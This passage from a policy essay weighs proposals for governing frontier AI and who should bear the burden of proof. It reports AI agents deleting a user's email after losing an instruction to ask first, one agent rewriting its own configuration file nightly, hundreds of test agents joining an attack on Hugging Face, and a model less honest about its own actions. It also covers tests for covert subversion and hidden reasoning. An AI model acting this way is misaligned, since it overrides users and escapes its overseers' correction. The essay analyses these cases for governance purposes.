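Großmann extends the argument to whole societies. He argues that many AI systems that are each "aligned", meaning they act as people intend, can still do harm together through competition and feedback. Suppose job applicants use AI to write hundreds of applications each, and employers respond by using AI to reject most of them. Both sides may end up worse off even though every system does what its user wants, and testing either system alone would not reveal the problem.

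He concludes that alignment is useful but cannot guarantee safety. He discusses an opposing proposal to align AI with principles that people agree on through a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but thinks the difficulty then becomes deciding what process is fair. His argument does not show that collective effects are the larger danger. At Hugging Face, individual agents had already gone beyond what their developers intended.

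A different problem arises when a system changes after somebody has tested it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, first posted in 2025, discuss open-ended AI, which keeps producing things that are new to the people observing it. Let *R* be the harm that an assessor expects from an output, given what the assessor knows today, and let *ε* be the most that anyone is willing to accept. A safety judgement fails over time if

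*R*(an early output) ≤ *ε*, but *R*(some later output) > *ε*

An assessor who examines only early outputs would wrongly approve the system. Sheth and colleagues therefore want developers to do the safety research before deploying such systems on a large scale.

The examples come from existing agents that are only partly open-ended. An agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, was managing a user's email. When its working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another agent added instructions to its own configuration file every night, and people noticed only two weeks later.

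Part of their definition supports the other side, because they count a system as open-ended only if observers can predict it better the more they have seen of it. Watching one in a small trial should therefore teach people something. They also accept that a system can keep producing new things without becoming misaligned. Their argument is therefore strongest against relying on a single approval. No test before launch could have found the instructions that the OpenClaw agent later wrote for itself, but anyone comparing its configuration file with the original each morning would have found them after one night.

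## What is now proposed for AI, and who bears the burden of proof

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI have to decide how much evidence to wait for. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments in 2025, calls this the evidence dilemma. If governments act early on weak evidence, their rules may be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm first. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same choice and thinks research could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of the risks.

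Decisions about AI can go wrong in two familiar ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real harm. Choosing which error to risk is harder with AI because people often learn what a more capable system can do only by building one, which creates the danger at the same time as the evidence.

Karnofsky suggests treating safety rules like an early version of a product. Companies would adopt rough "if-then commitments", promising certain precautions if a model shows certain abilities, and improve them as they find faults. This applies trial and error to the rules themselves, which suits voluntary promises because companies can change them quickly. But a company can just as quickly weaken a promise that has become expensive.

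The main proposals differ in what happens while the evidence is still inconclusive.

| Proposal | Default when the evidence is inconclusive | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation first | Companies build and release | Objectors must show that serious harm is likely |
| Resilience | Companies build and release while society strengthens its defences | Objectors must show that better defences would not be enough |
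| Preparing powers | Companies carry on while the government gets ready to act | The government must show that it needs to use its powers |
| Pacing | Companies continue after tests and waiting periods | Developers must show at set points that their safeguards are adequate |
| Halting | Nobody trains more capable general systems | Developers must convince others that going further is safe |

### Innovation first

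Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies permissionless innovation to AI. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), he would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards. If nobody can foresee how AI will develop, rules written now may address the wrong dangers.

Winter and Bullock reject his conclusion but give some good evidence for it. The United States largely left the early internet alone, which looks wise in hindsight. In 1992 it passed a law to head off problems with home taping, and the personal computer made that law mostly obsolete almost at once. These are only two cases, and Winter and Bullock chose them to make a point, but they do show how a rule can fail to do what it was meant to do.

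They reply that people who want no new rules usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power stations. Thierer already accepts controls on uranium and bazookas, so he and more cautious people disagree partly on a factual question, whether AI will become dangerous enough to need similar controls.

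President Trump's case for speed rests more on rivalry than on uncertainty about AI's effects. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, even a dangerous technology is safer if Americans control it than if someone else does.

In 2025 House Republicans passed a bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called this "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate removed the ban. The symmetry objection applies to the ban too, since it would have been a large, lasting intervention whose effects nobody could foresee. It would also have prevented people from comparing the results of different state rules.

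### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society better able to withstand failures. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few people or organizations because that would create single points of failure. If change is that slow, people will notice most harms while they are still small enough to correct.

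OpenAI states in its principles that power should not be concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and Pachocki draw a comparison with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving.

The car is an awkward example because Collingridge used it to show that people discover a technology's harms only once it has become hard to change. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after he thought change would have been easy. Society did survive and adapt, so the history supports relying on resilience when harm builds up slowly and no single accident is catastrophic.

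The best reply is that people may not have sixty years to adjust to AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI is easiest to adopt at an AI company, and that its effects on employment have so far been unclear, which fits their forecast. But slow adoption would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke into its systems were still being tested.

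### Preparing powers without using them

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

1. AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what their benefits and risks will be.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
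4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Suppose AI systems become, by some measure, twice as capable every six months. A government that needs two years to hire experts and pass a law will face systems 16 times as capable as those that alarmed it. If it already has the experts and legal powers and needs only six months to act, the systems will be only twice as capable. Preparation therefore has option value even if the government never uses its powers.

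They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. A measure with a 5% chance of success is worth its cost if success is worth more than 20 times that cost, which may well be true here. But the same reasoning would justify nearly every measure proposed, so it does not help a government with a limited number of experts decide what to do first.

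Deciding when to use the powers is harder. Winter and Bullock would wait until it is clear that AI poses an intolerable risk, which brings back the evidence dilemma, because people will disagree about when the risk is clear. A government could agree on signposts in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest. Without them, it might be otherwise ready to act but lack agreement that it is time to do so.

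### Pacing

Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and on 30 November he proposed five principles for an American law. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) explains several of them. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. The other two principles are a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing in general.

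Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei believes the risks depend heavily on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most problems with existing systems, but thinks Amodei's case is weak here because he asserts that things will turn out well without arguing for it. If nobody knows how to make much stronger systems safe, a little extra time may not be enough.

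The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

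To see the effect of such a wait, suppose that a developer needs 180 days to build a new model, and that each model halves the time needed to build the next. Without the wait, the building times of 180 days, 90, 45 and so on add up to 360 days, so in theory an unlimited number of generations would appear within a year. A 14-day wait after each model would limit the number to 27 in the first two years, a 60-day wait to seven, and a 90-day wait to five.

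Real research also needs experiments and computer chips, so nobody will build an unlimited number of models in a year. But the example shows that a waiting period has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. A 60-day wait makes a 180-day cycle a third longer and a five-day cycle 13 times as long. However, a waiting period limits the number of steps but not the size of each one. Sixty days may be long enough to find a fault that shows up in conversation but too short to find an effect on employment.

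Who bears the burden of proof also depends on what happens when the wait ends. If the developer may proceed unless an agency extends the wait, the agency has to find a reason to object, whereas a developer that needs a licence has to give the agency a reason to agree. American drug law moved from the first arrangement to the second in 1962. Before then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected by a deadline. Amodei's waiting period resembles the older law, while his proposal for testing models before release could resemble the newer one, depending on whether the developer or the agency has to make the case.

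OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei's November essay within hours. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor what a model is doing.

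To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

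Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. If regulators limited perplexity alone, developers would have a reason to seek improvements it doesn't measure. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code.

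Both plans ask developers to demonstrate safety, but Amodei would have them satisfy public agencies or licensed testers, while OpenAI's post relies on standards that companies agree among themselves. The post does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI has separately proposed international standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

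OpenAI sounds much more cautious about the most extreme case, fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up humanity's control of its future. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but nobody outside the company can yet enforce it.

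### Halting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

These positions rest on the argument from ruin. Critics can reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident about systems that do not exist yet. If nobody can foresee what superintelligence will do, nobody can be sure it will be fatal. But the case for a ban doesn't require their certainty, because someone who thinks extinction is only 10% likely might also want to stop development, depending on how much AI could extend people's lives.

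Requiring consensus can also block beneficial projects. In the earlier model with five careful agents, requiring unanimity did so 58% of the time. "Broad" consensus is weaker than unanimity, but the statement's signatories would have to agree on how much weaker before the requirement could guide a government.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked for something narrower in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would use the pause to make them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but he says companies blocked them for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention".

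On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many advanced chips it takes to train a dangerous model. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 of them fairly easily. But if better methods cut the number needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, about 410 chips would be enough after five years, and inspectors would have to watch far more buildings.

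Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this conclusion. They suggest an international authority monitor anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced 2024 chips. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years. It would also be weaker if governments controlled the supply of new chips, since a few companies make most of the advanced ones.

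### Objections to going slower

Rivals may not slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of such a lead. If American developers waited 90 days for each new generation and Chinese developers did not wait, a 12-month lead would disappear after about four generations.

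Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including a chip security bill that he supports. Trying to keep China behind makes it hard to ask the country to join a slowdown, and may also be why Chinese commentators do not regard his proposal as neutral. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, as calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

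Competition within the United States causes the same problem. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with an example in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Suppose, in addition, that the chance is 90% if everyone slows down. If Anthropic stops and the others follow with probability *q*, the chance of a good outcome is

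0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.3*q*

This is above 80% only if *q* is more than two-thirds. A law could raise *q*, which is a good reason for a company to ask for one. But the 80% figure depends on the company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals. Several companies can each believe this and keep going because of it, but they cannot all be right.

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier companies let the incumbents write them and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, observes that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors made no progress.

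A selfish motive does not make a proposal wrong. Governments can also limit the damage by applying the rules only to the largest training runs and by letting newcomers and outside scientists help write them. Some steps have been expensive for the incumbents. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and went beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hopes to build future models on the same base, so it did not lose all the work.

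It is difficult to verify that a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model or will see the work begin. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic's mention of the delay in an October filing to investors is some evidence that it is real, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. UA.News also reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, a move that evaluators inside the company could confirm.

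Delay also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. In a 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without better medicine. Considering only existing people, he finds that even high risks are often worth taking. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and pause briefly before using it fully.

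By a rough calculation, a short delay in building superintelligence is justified even if it only slightly lowers the chance that everyone dies, but not if nobody learns anything during it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only deaths among people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.4 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about 0.04 points.

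### What binds developers now

Most laws specific to frontier AI require developers to disclose what they do, not to prove that a model is safe. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks. New York's takes effect in January 2027. A company can meet a disclosure requirement by publishing a weak policy, though outsiders can then criticise it.

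The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, including with fines. Its Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements.

The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

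OpenAI has begun to put more of the burden of proof on itself. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have used for years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

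One difficulty is finding arguments that do not fail together. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, tests did not provoke it, models did not attempt it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it.

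Like the layered safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, these claims would together give much more assurance than any one of them alone if their errors were independent. But a model that can hide its intentions in tests might also be good at hiding its reasoning, so several of the claims could be wrong at once.

Apollo is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI appointed in November. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI will choose which staff the team can speak to and may withhold some information. METR's agreement covers less than METR had proposed.

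The terms protect the assessors to some extent. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI still decides much of what the assessors see. This arrangement is better than relying on the company's word, but weaker than an inspection by a body with the legal right to enter.

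California is trying to establish stronger obligations through the courts. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and a breach of the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI developer has identified.

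Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents, the penalties would total about $1.75 million, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The orders about testing and the loss of profits could matter much more.

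Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Both could be right. Perhaps nobody foresaw that hundreds of agents would join an attack on that company, but engineers already knew that capable software might escape from a badly secured test. If the court accepts Bonta's view, developers will have a stronger reason to guard against familiar kinds of failure, even when they cannot predict the details.
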